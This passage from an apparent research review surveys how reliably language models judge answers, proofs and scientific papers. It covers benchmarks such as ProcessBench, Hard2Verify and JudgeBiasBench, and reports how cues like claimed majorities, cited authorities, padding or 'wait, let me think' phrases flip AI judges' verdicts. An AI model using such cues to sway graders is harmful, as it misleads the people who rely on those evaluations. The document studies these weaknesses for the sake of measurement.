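*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) studied the same problem with more combinations of models. Models checked their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Checking another family's work was often the most useful. Stronger models were less effective than weaker ones at checking their own solutions, but more effective at checking those of other families. The paper attributes this to a tendency to favour solutions that resemble the judge's own reasoning, and found that training a model to reason can strengthen this tendency. A developer who wants to catch errors should therefore avoid using the same model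 as writer and judge, although models from different companies may also share some mistakes.

### When both answers are wrong

In pairwise tests, the judge can usually rely on one of the answers being right. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) removed this guarantee by asking judges whether the first, the second, both or neither of two answers to a maths problem was correct. Eight open-weight models judged answers to problems from three datasets, ranging from school-level sums to competition questions.

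The best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both answers were correct, and did worst when both were wrong. A judge that could solve the problem would find this case easy, since neither answer would match its own. But problems that two models both get wrong are mostly hard, so the judge often can't solve them either. If the two wrong answers agree, the judge may also take that as a sign that they are right.

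Judges' overall accuracy fell as the problems got harder. Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict on 90% of the school-level problems and 61% of the competition problems. Qwen 2.5 72B was the best at solving the problems, but the 14B model from the same family was more accurate at judging pairs with exactly one correct answer, by 77% to 64% on the school-level set and 80% to 70% on the competition set. Evidently, a model that can solve a problem won't necessarily use that ability when it judges.

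The judges also trusted strong models too much. When only the weaker of two models was right, the judges often picked its answer less than 20% of the time. Stephan and colleagues suspect this is because stronger models write more convincingly. The judges may also share the stronger models' mistakes, since a question that misleads a strong model is more likely to mislead the judge too.

Using these judges to pick the better of two answers to each question didn't reliably improve accuracy. It made more sense to have the judge model answer the question itself and take a majority vote among its answer and the other two. Reading the two answers first evidently gave the judge no reliable advantage over solving the problem.

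### How much does the link depend on difficulty?

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison of solving and judging. They used 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o as both solvers and judges, on about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning about written passages. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, which gave a fairly precise measure of how often it could solve that problem. Each judge then assessed up to eight of every model's answers to each problem, one at a time, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible.

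Averaged over all problems, better solvers were better judges, and the relationship was nearly linear. This agrees with earlier work, reviewed by Zhou and colleagues, which found that judges performed very differently on questions they could answer and questions they couldn't. But the pattern changed when the researchers separated the problems by difficulty, measured as the average success rate of all 15 models.

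On medium problems, which 40% to 50% of attempts solved, a model's accuracy as a judge rose steadily with its accuracy as a solver (correlation above 0.9). On hard problems, which 10% to 30% of attempts solved, being a better solver helped much less. In maths, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65. In the other two subjects, it hardly rose, and on hard reasoning problems it was worse than guessing. On easy problems, judging improved sharply once a model could solve about 90% of them.

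The judges' written reasoning gives direct evidence that they solve the problems themselves. In the cases Zhou and colleagues examined, judges tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the given one. When judges rejected correct answers to hard problems, a separate model found a mistake in the judge's own solution 39.1% of the time. The remaining false alarms must have had other causes, or the separate model missed the judge's mistake.

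Harder problems raised the false-alarm rate but had no consistent effect on the detection rate. The simple model above explains why, if it is adapted to a judge that sees one answer and accepts it only when it matches its own. Such a judge wrongly rejects a correct answer whenever it fails to solve the problem, so

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = 1 - p, \qquad \text{detection rate} = 1 - (1-p)\,w$$

Suppose *w* is 0.1 and *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.3. False alarms rise from 10% to 70%, but the detection rate falls only from 99% to 93%. A judge that gets the problem wrong still rejects most wrong answers, because its own wrong answer usually differs from the one it is judging.

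### Strong models make mistakes that are harder to catch

The detection rate depended much more on which model had made the mistake. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Both figures cover the same problems, so the difference doesn't come from giving the stronger model harder ones. The two Qwen models may share some mistakes because they come from the same company, but detection fell in the same way for nearly every judge, including reasoning models.

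Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Strong models make fewer of these, but they may overlook a case early on and then argue consistently from there. Checking is easier than solving for the weak models' mistakes, since a judge can notice a contradiction without knowing the answer. But a judge can't notice a missing case unless it thinks of the case itself.

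A detection rate of 17% is too low for a judge that always solves the problem itself. By the formula above, the detection rate can't be lower than *p*, so Qwen2.5-72B would have had to solve at most 17% of these problems and reach the same wrong answer nearly every time it failed. It seems more likely that it often accepted a coherent solution after reading it, without working out its own.

Even with a stronger judge, filtering out wrong answers gave strong models only a limited benefit. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter maths answers. When strong models wrote the answers, filtering with either judge raised the share of correct answers by ten points at most. The benefit was much larger when weaker models wrote them. On one set of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o had filtered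 both models' answers.

### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

Factual questions give the clearest evidence that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked recent models for the final scores of past basketball games and, in a separate test, whether a given score was correct. For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting recalled the right score 50% of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.84.

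A judge that had to recall each score before comparing would have accepted only about half of the correct ones, so GPT-5.4 must have recognised many scores that it couldn't produce. Part of the gap between checking and recall comes from the format, since a yes-or-no answer is much easier to guess than a score. But after adjusting for guessing, so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, GPT-5.4 still reached 68% when checking scores and about 50% when recalling them.

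To find out how the gap arises, Davidson and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm each fact before they learned to state it. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. Checking a fact therefore has the largest advantage over stating it when a model has seen the fact a moderate number of times. Models often could not recall or recognise old lottery numbers, which few web pages repeat, but they could usually do both with recent share-price data.

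A judge can approve an outdated answer even when it would answer the question correctly itself. Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to replace an old one. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but they also continued to confirm the old one. Commercial models showed a milder form of this problem with music charts. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the stated position a week earlier or later.

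Here too, more reasoning barely changed how often the models recalled a fact or their overall accuracy in checking one. It mainly made GPT-5.4 more likely to say yes to both true and false statements.

Two other results that seem to favour checking are weaker than they look because of how the papers measured success. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check each step of their own solutions to very difficult maths problems. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right when solving. But a judge that approved every step would match the solving rate exactly, so a model needs little skill at finding errors to exceed it.

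The opposite problem affects *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), which tested whether models draw valid conclusions from medical statements. Its judges often exceeded 70% accuracy on tasks where the solver was below 50%. But if a solver is right on 25% of cases, a judge can reach 75% accuracy by rejecting every answer. On the hardest type of task, compositional grounding, the judges' accuracy was only 20% to 60%.

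### What should happen as models get better at solving?

If judging depends on solving, judges should score higher on a fixed test as they get better at solving problems. JudgeBench scores fit this prediction, rising from 57% for GPT-4o to above 80% for reasoning models. In the simple model, a judge that can solve 90% of the questions is right at least 90% of the time, even if every mistake it makes matches the wrong answer it is shown.

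A new test built from the newest models' mistakes could be as hard as JudgeBench was in 2024. Researchers using the same method would keep only the questions that a leading model sometimes gets wrong, so even a very capable model would again have middling accuracy as a solver. Suppose it solved half of these questions, and its mistakes as a judge matched the wrong answer 80% of the time. It would then judge 55% of the pairs correctly. Judges from other families would probably do better, as GPT-4o did on Claude's pairs, but they would still have to judge wrong answers with few visible slips.

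Even if a judge scores low on such a test, fewer errors may reach users, because stronger models make fewer mistakes to begin with and this can outweigh a fall in the detection rate. Suppose a weak model gets 40% of its answers wrong and a judge detects 68% of the errors, while a strong model gets 10% wrong and the judge detects only 17%. Undetected errors would then reach users in about 13% of the weak model's answers and 8% of the strong model's, even though the judge catches few of the strong model's errors.

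## Can better judges find the faulty step in a long argument?

Better judges find more of the faulty steps in a long argument, and models trained to reason find far more than older general-purpose models. But even the leading judges of mid-2026 missed many, rejecting just over 70% of flawed university-level proofs and giving the right reason for about 55%.

Finding the faulty step in a long argument is harder than picking the better of two answers. When a judge compares a right answer with a wrong one, there must be a mistake, and the judge can look for it where the two diverge. A single argument may contain no mistake, so the judge has to check every step and could raise a false alarm at any of them. If a judge wrongly objected to 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, it would object to at least one step in about half of all flawless 13-step arguments (1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49).

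A solution can also reach the right final answer despite a faulty step, and a judge that checks only the answer would pass it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had mathematicians read model-written solutions step by step. When the final answer was right, the mathematicians still found a faulty step in 3.5% of solutions to school-level problems and 51.8% of solutions to the hardest problems.

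A judge can succeed at three levels: reporting that an error exists, locating it, and explaining it. One *ProcessBench* problem asks for an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. One step of the solution uses the incorrect formula cos θ = cos(180° − θ). A judge that rejects the solution reaches the first level, one that points to this step reaches the second, and one that also explains that the formula is missing a minus sign reaches the third.

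### Noticing an error and locating it

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested the first two levels separately by planting errors. They took 450 maths solutions, with a median length of 13 steps, in which human labellers had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it, for example by changing "add" to "subtract".

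In the first task, the judge received the solution only up to the changed step and had to determine whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In the second, it received the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step or report that there was none. The researchers also ran both tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | One step: detected | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: error reported | Whole solution: exact step named | Whole solution: false alarms |
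|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate on single steps, but it also objected to 29.6% of the correct ones. When false alarms are subtracted, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scored highest on both tasks, and DeepSeek scored lowest on single steps.

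All three judges did much worse on whole solutions. The best Δ fell from 0.82 to 0.54, because the judges reported an error in 40% to 55% of the clean solutions. Some of those reports may be correct, since the human labellers could have missed a mistake, but it is unlikely that so many solutions were faulty. The judges must still have been more lenient with each step than in the first task. If they had raised false alarms at the same rate per step as in that task, and independently across steps, they would have flagged at least three-quarters of clean 13-step solutions.

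When the judges named the wrong step, they tended to name one that came too early. The average error was 0.4 steps too early for DeepSeek, 0.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 for o4-mini. These averages include correct answers, so the actual misses were much larger. When o4-mini reported an error but named the wrong step, it was more than five steps off on average, probably because it had objected to something else. Mittal and Arike suspect that judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious instead of reading on.

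Errors in symbols were easier to catch than errors in words. When judging single steps, o4-mini caught 93% to 95% of the changes that swapped a number or an operator, but only 81% of the 37 moderate rewrites, which changed more of the wording and still read naturally.

The judges had more trouble with missing steps. In a third task, Mittal and Arike deleted steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the judges still gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave about 2.2 when it could see the deleted steps. The size of the gap is uncertain because that reference score comes from a model rather than a person, but the judges clearly accepted reasoning with large parts missing.

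### How much better are reasoning models at step-level mathematics?

*ProcessBench* tests judges on mistakes that models made on their own. It has 3,400 solutions from 12 open-weight models, and a judge must name the first faulty step or report that every step is correct. The researchers kept a solution only if at least three experts agreed on its label, and they discarded about 30% of solutions under this rule.

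The main score is balanced F1, which combines the share *a* of faulty solutions in which the judge names the right step with the share *b* of sound solutions that it passes:

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Balanced F1 is stricter than balanced accuracy on judges that favor one verdict. A judge that passes every solution gets 50% for balanced accuracy but zero for balanced F1.

In December 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9. The gap grew from 14 points on school-level problems (79.2 versus 93.2) to 29 points on the hardest set (53.5 versus 82.4).

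*Hard2Verify*, from October 2025, is much harder. It has 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and experts spent over 500 hours labelling the steps. The paper gives two averages for each judge, and the counts in this table are the ones that reproduce both exactly.

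| Judge | First error located (of 158 faulty solutions) | Sound solutions passed (of 42) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 41 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19 | 39 | 21.3 |
| o3 | 74 | 31 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 78 | 33 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 33 | 69.7 |

GPT-5 located five times as many first errors as GPT-4.1 but raised six more false alarms. A lower threshold for objecting is unlikely to explain the gain, since the judge also had to name the right step. Llama 3.3 70B, which had scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench*, judged nearly everything correct.

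The same model also did better with more reasoning. When judges had to label every step, gpt-oss 120B's balanced F1 rose from 61.5 at its low reasoning setting to 74.6 at its high one. Asking for a verdict on each step, and taking the first step marked wrong as the answer, raised GPT-5's score for locating errors from 69.7 to 75.7. The same change lowered GPT-4.1's score from 21.3 to 11.9, so whether a prompt helps may depend on how strong the judge is.

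The errors that judges miss are often gaps in the argument rather than false statements. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they agreed at a single point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. An open-weight judge from ByteDance approved both steps.

A faulty step may be hard to find partly because of the argument around it. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a simple formal language that a program can check. The models often made logical errors in their proofs that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own. Writing a proof isn't the same as judging one, but this suggests that a model can accept an invalid step in context even when it can reject that step in isolation.

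### Do judges reject proofs for the right reason?

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on all three levels of success. Its set has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts read each proof to the end and separated minor slips from errors that break the argument, because the first mistake in a proof is often harmless.

Another model, which agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time, then compared each judge's objections with the experts' notes. In the table, "right reason" means the judge rejected a flawed proof, and its explanation and location of the error matched the experts' closely enough. The last column is the sensitivity *d′* introduced earlier, calculated here from the published acceptance and rejection rates.

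| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1, reasons included | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 47.9 | 1.4 |

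DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 are effectively tied at the top. When GPT-5.5 rejected a flawed proof, its reason was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time, so judging it by its verdicts alone considerably overstates how well it finds errors.

The ranking seems to depend mainly on how readily each judge rejects a proof. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly twice as many flawed proofs as Opus 4.8, but it also rejected 21% of the valid ones, while Opus rejected 4%. Measured by *d′*, all five judges separated valid proofs from flawed ones about equally well. This estimate is rough, and the differences may have been narrowed by the choice of proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept those on which a 35B model's verdicts varied between runs. Still, a developer who wants fewer false alarms could reasonably prefer Opus. When it rejected a flawed proof, its reason was right more than 90% of the time.

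A model that writes good proofs isn't necessarily good at judging them. Opus 4.8 ranked second to GPT-5.5 at writing undergraduate-level proofs, yet it accepted 62% of the flawed proofs it judged. Across all the models, better proof writers were generally better at rejecting bad proofs, but some also rejected valid proofs over minor issues.

Comparing these scores with those from *Hard2Verify* can't show a trend from 2025 to 2026, because the newer test is evidently much harder, at least for gpt-oss 120B. For the verdict alone, that judge had a balanced F1 of 83.7 on *Hard2Verify* and 55.0 on the newer test.

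### How do judges compare with experts?

The best evidence outside mathematics comes from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which introduced five datasets. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth mixes questions on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict logical grammar. Experts either approved each argument or described what was wrong with it.

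In the main medical set, the errors are GPT-4's own mistakes on exam questions that it mostly got wrong. For law, surgery and Lojban, the researchers had models argue for both the right and the wrong answer, and experts marked the sentences that were false, illogical or misleading. The science and mathematics errors were planted, and experts rewrote many of the science ones to make them more deceptive.

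Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with newer models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table compares the best model on each task with human experts. The verdict score is a standard F1 score for recognising correct material, where 1 is perfect. The explanation score is the share of errors described correctly.

| Subject | Verdict: best model | Verdict: experts | Explanation: best model | Explanation: experts |
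|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |

Experts keep a small lead in verdicts on law and Lojban and in explaining errors in surgery, but all of these leads are within the margin of error. In the 2025 version, the Lojban experts were well ahead of every model, and only o3 has since caught up with them.

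The comparison with experts is less reliable than it looks. The surgery experts' explanation score is based on 39 flawed sentences. In the medical exam set, the expert baseline comes from a single clinician, and an explanation counted as correct only if it matched another clinician's description of the problem. A clinician who identified a different but valid problem would therefore get no credit.

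There is no human baseline for science and mathematics. Instead, Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct solution along with the flawed one. It identified 79% of the first errors in science, while the best judge without that help identified 69%. In mathematics, the figures were 91% and 87%. Evidently, a model can find some errors once it can see the correct solution.

Here too, a judge can reach the right verdict but give the wrong explanation. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error.

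A true conclusion can make faulty reasoning harder to notice, and the programming set shows this most clearly. Judges read an argument about whether a program works and had to say what was wrong with it. The best model identified the problem 77% of the time when the conclusion was false, but 40% of the time when the conclusion was true and the reasoning was faulty. Human programmers fell from 60% to 26%, so the task may be partly ambiguous, but people seem to have the same weakness.

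### Errors in scientific papers

A scientific paper is longer than any of these arguments, and its errors may lie in a method, a table or a claim several pages from the evidence. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to plant errors in peer-reviewed papers, each of which invalidated a key claim. GPT-5 was the best judge on the 713 pairs of papers and errors, but it identified only 39.1% of the errors when allowed to list ten suspect passages per paper.

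In the 2026 tests by Litvak and by Zubeldia and colleagues, described earlier, GPT-5.5 found most of the errors planted in psychology and astrophysics papers. But the three studies planted different errors, so the rise from 39% doesn't measure progress. And because the errors were planted, none of the studies shows how often a judge would find scientists' own mistakes.

### Do planted and natural errors give the same ranking of judges?

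Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving the same judges planted and natural errors in otherwise similar arguments, but there are good reasons to expect a difference. In *C²-Faith*, the steps after the planted error come from the original, correct solution, so they may not fit the changed step, and a judge that reads the whole solution can detect the mismatch. When a model makes its own mistake, it usually carries the wrong result forward, so the later steps are consistent with it.

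*C²-Faith* and *Hard2Verify* both tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which allows a rough comparison. The balanced F1 scores for *C²-Faith* are calculated from its published rates.

| Judge | Planted: error located | Planted: false alarms | Planted: balanced F1 | Natural: first error located | Natural: false alarms | Natural: balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 55% | 51 | 12% | 7% | 21 |
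| o4-mini | 68% | 40% | 64 | 42% | 7% | 58 |

The order is the same, but o4-mini's lead is almost three times as large on natural errors. GPT-4.1 objected to more than half of the clean solutions in *C²-Faith* but to only 3 of the 42 sound ones in *Hard2Verify*, where it approved almost everything. The *Hard2Verify* problems are much harder and the instructions differ, so the source of the errors can't explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who saw only the planted-error results would expect GPT-4.1 to raise too many alarms, but on hard proofs the greater risk is that it raises almost none.

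*FindTheFlaws* provides a second comparison because it tested the same models on both kinds of error. In the 2026 version, o3 was the best at explaining both GPT-4's own medical mistakes and the planted errors in science. The ranking changed more with the subject than with the kind of error. Claude models explained errors in law well, but o3-mini did very poorly there despite doing well on the science questions.

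## Are better judges still swayed by length, tone and other surface cues?

Better judges are much harder to sway than the judges of 2023 and 2024, but a long answer or a fluent chain of reasoning can still lead them to accept a mistake. Training a judge to reason protects it against some surface cues, but there is little evidence that it makes the judge less swayed by length.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger to illustrate how a cue hides an error. One answer correctly picks 0.9. The other picks 0.11 but includes the phrase "after detailed examination of the decimal values", a reference to an invented book, or the word "undoubtedly". A judge could find the error by comparing the two decimals, so one that prefers the wrong answer has skipped that comparison and given the answer credit for looking careful.

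A wrong verdict doesn't prove that the cue was responsible, because the judge might have made the same mistake without it. The standard test therefore has two rounds. A judge first compares two answers of known quality. The researchers then add a cue that favours the worse answer, without changing which answer is better, and the judge compares them again. The flip rate is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts that were right before the cue and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts that were right before the cue}}$$

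Some papers instead report a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same. This is less informative because a judge that gives the same wrong verdict twice counts as robust. When only a few verdicts flip, the cue may not be the cause. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that typing errors alone changed 1.2% to 10.7% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

The first tests were small. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained numbered lists, made the lists repetitive, and checked whether judges preferred the padded versions. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested six judges on 12 biases. Claude 3.5 was generally the most resilient, but more advanced models didn't always do better. Surface cues had more effect when the two answers were close in quality.

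### Do reasoning models resist cues better?

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning counterparts. It paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, from the same family, and Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70B, a version of it that learned to reason from R1. GPT-4o was the fifth judge. The paper tested the judges on four sets of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer, and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro in maths, chemistry, history and psychology.

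The researchers added either a false claim that most people favoured the wrong answer or a statement from an authority endorsing it. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy in percentage points. The figures are averages over the four preference sets and the four factual subjects, calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Majority claim: preferences | Majority claim: facts | Authority: preferences | Authority: facts |
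|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −1.0 | +5.3 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −36.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −13.8 |
| R1-70B (reasoning) | −27.8 | −3.0 | +3.0 | −19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −20.5 | −2.3 | +2.5 | −11.3 |

On the preference sets, both reasoning models in Wang and colleagues' tests lost less accuracy to majority claims than their non-reasoning relatives, by about 9 and 12 points. Wang and colleagues still conclude that reasoning models were no more robust to such claims. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, lost far less accuracy than either reasoning model, so other differences between the models seem to matter more than reasoning.

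A claimed majority hurt the models' judgments a lot when the better answer was a matter of preference, but hardly at all when the question had a factual answer. The pattern was reversed for a cited authority. Wang and colleagues suspect that models defer to experts when they are unsure about technical questions. In one chemistry example, R1 first reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then switched to the one the authority endorsed.

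Only the large differences in this table deserve much trust, because R1-70B scored 37% on the unaltered maths questions in one test and 57% in another, even though the questions should have been the same.

An irrelevant sentence attached to the better answer also reduced accuracy less for the reasoning models. On the preference set with the largest effects, remarks such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend" lowered R1's accuracy from 68% to 56% and DeepSeek-V3's from 70% to 40%.

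The study also found that R1 had an unexpected bias toward the second answer. On the same preference set, R1 was right 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first. Wang and colleagues guessed that R1 treats the first answer as a draft and the second as a conclusion, because its training texts usually contain long reasoning followed by a final answer. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the judges' preference for the second answer grew.

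They call this superficial reflection bias, and it is a concern for anyone judging the output of reasoning models, which is full of such phrases. But they tested the phrase only on DeepSeek models, and it also affected V3, which isn't trained to reason, so reasoning training can't be the whole cause. Later results from Zhou and colleagues support this. The phrase overturned 11% of R1's correct verdicts and 9% of those of o4-mini, another reasoning model, but 34% of those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with no reasoning mode.

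### Which cues lose their effect on stronger judges?

The broadest comparison of weak and strong judges comes from JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. For each of 12 biases, they drew 500 pairs of answers that people had already compared. For cues inside the answers, such as length or tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each pair so that only the worse answer had the cue. For other cues, the researchers added a sentence or swapped the order of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rechecked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers dropped those where its choice no longer matched the human preference.

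The table shows each judge's flip rate and its accuracy on the unaltered pairs. The last column is calculated from the published counts of flips in both directions.

| Judge | Accuracy without the cue | Flip rate | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.1% | 42.4% | 46.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 12.4% | 78.2% |
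| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 81.8% |

The cues pushed GPT-3.5's accuracy below chance but lowered that of the strongest judges by only two to five points. The strongest judges' flip rates overstate this loss because they also count verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. A cue that favours the worse answer can't have caused the changes from wrong to right, so a good part of Claude's 10% flip rate is probably a reaction to any rewording. For GPT-3.5 the counts were 1,087 and 118, which looks much more like an effect of the cues themselves.

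However, the benchmark may understate how much surface cues sway strong judges. If a cue fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro during the recheck, the researchers would have dropped the pair, assuming the rewrite had changed which answer was better. The recheck removed 209 of the 500 length pairs. Some presumably had bad rewrites, but others may have had the most effective cues in the set.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the robustness of Claude, R1 and o4-mini to strong reasoning. The evidence for this is weak, because Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which answers without long reasoning, had almost the same flip rate as o4-mini and lost less accuracy.

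Strength doesn't protect equally against all cues. These are the flip rates for nine of the 12 biases, in percent:

| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Kimi K2 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific-looking details | 45.5 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Cited authority | 28.2 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| Order of the answers | 52.8 | 25.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Length | 66.0 | 13.0 | 30.5 | 22.5 | 11.2 |
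| Claimed majority | 43.6 | 22.6 | 8.8 | 15.1 | 19.5 |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1 | 12.2 | 13.7 | 17.6 | 22.1 |
| "Wait, let me think" | 13.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Stated race | 21.7 | 16.9 | 25.5 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| Stated gender | 16.3 | 13.4 | 18.9 | 8.9 | 10.3 |

Spurious details and citations lost most of their effect on the stronger judges. Length still overturned nearly a third of o4-mini's correct verdicts, and formatting swayed Claude more than any other cue did. Stated race and gender flipped the stronger judges' verdicts almost as often as the weaker judges', and o4-mini was more sensitive to both than GPT-3.5. But the identity test added a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer, and a judge could reasonably mark a chatbot's answer down for opening with an irrelevant and false remark.

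GPT-3.5's low figure for the "wait" phrase is also misleading, because the better answer always came first in that test and GPT-3.5 tends to choose the first answer.

Accuracy on unaltered pairs does not reliably predict robustness. Two 8B reward models built on Llama 3.1 were both right on about 83% of these pairs, but one had a flip rate of 11.4% and the other 23.3%. The more robust one, Skywork-Reward-V2, was trained on a larger and more carefully filtered set of preferences. The 7B to 13B models trained as judges before 2025, such as Prometheus 2, were mostly easier to sway than an untuned 7B model.

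More recent judges show a different pattern. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language-model judges from 2026 and two from 2024 for bias. The effect of answer order had almost disappeared in the newer judges, and none of them showed a bias towards the majority's choice. Emotional tone and cited authorities still had some effect. All five were also sensitive to extra length in the better answer. This may be a new bias, with judges penalising padding instead of rewarding it, or it may be a fair judgement if the padding made the answer worse.

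Researchers disagree about how much length still matters. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot questions, and found a length bias of about 0.01 or less in each. The paper notes that this result comes from one set of instructions and one way of varying length. JudgeBiasBench uses a harder test, in which the worse answer is lengthened, but none of its judges is from 2026. Length bias has probably shrunk but not disappeared.

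In one case, greater capability may hurt. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites 2026 research in which larger models deferred more than smaller ones to false legal information that sounded authoritative.

### Why do studies disagree about reasoning judges?

Two studies compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of similar models and disagreed on whether reasoning makes judges more robust to surface cues. Jayarao and colleagues added a cue to 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, or swapped the order of the answers, and found that Qwen3 4B kept its verdict more often with reasoning.

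| Cue | Verdict unchanged, reasoning off | Verdict unchanged, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claimed majority | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Named author, such as "ChatGPT" | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Author's social group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Longer wrong answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Most of the improvement came from maths and coding pairs. On those pairs, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 76% to 96%. On the subtle pairs in the Chat Hard part, naming the author changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning on than off.

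In *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four larger pairs of models on BiasBench, a set of 80 hand-written items designed to exploit judges' biases, and on LLMBar, in which the worse answer fails to do what the user asked. This report converts the BiasBench percentages into the number of items judged correctly.

| Models (non-reasoning / reasoning) | BiasBench: non-reasoning | BiasBench: reasoning | LLMBar: non-reasoning | LLMBar: reasoning |
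|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 65 of 80 | 52 of 80 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
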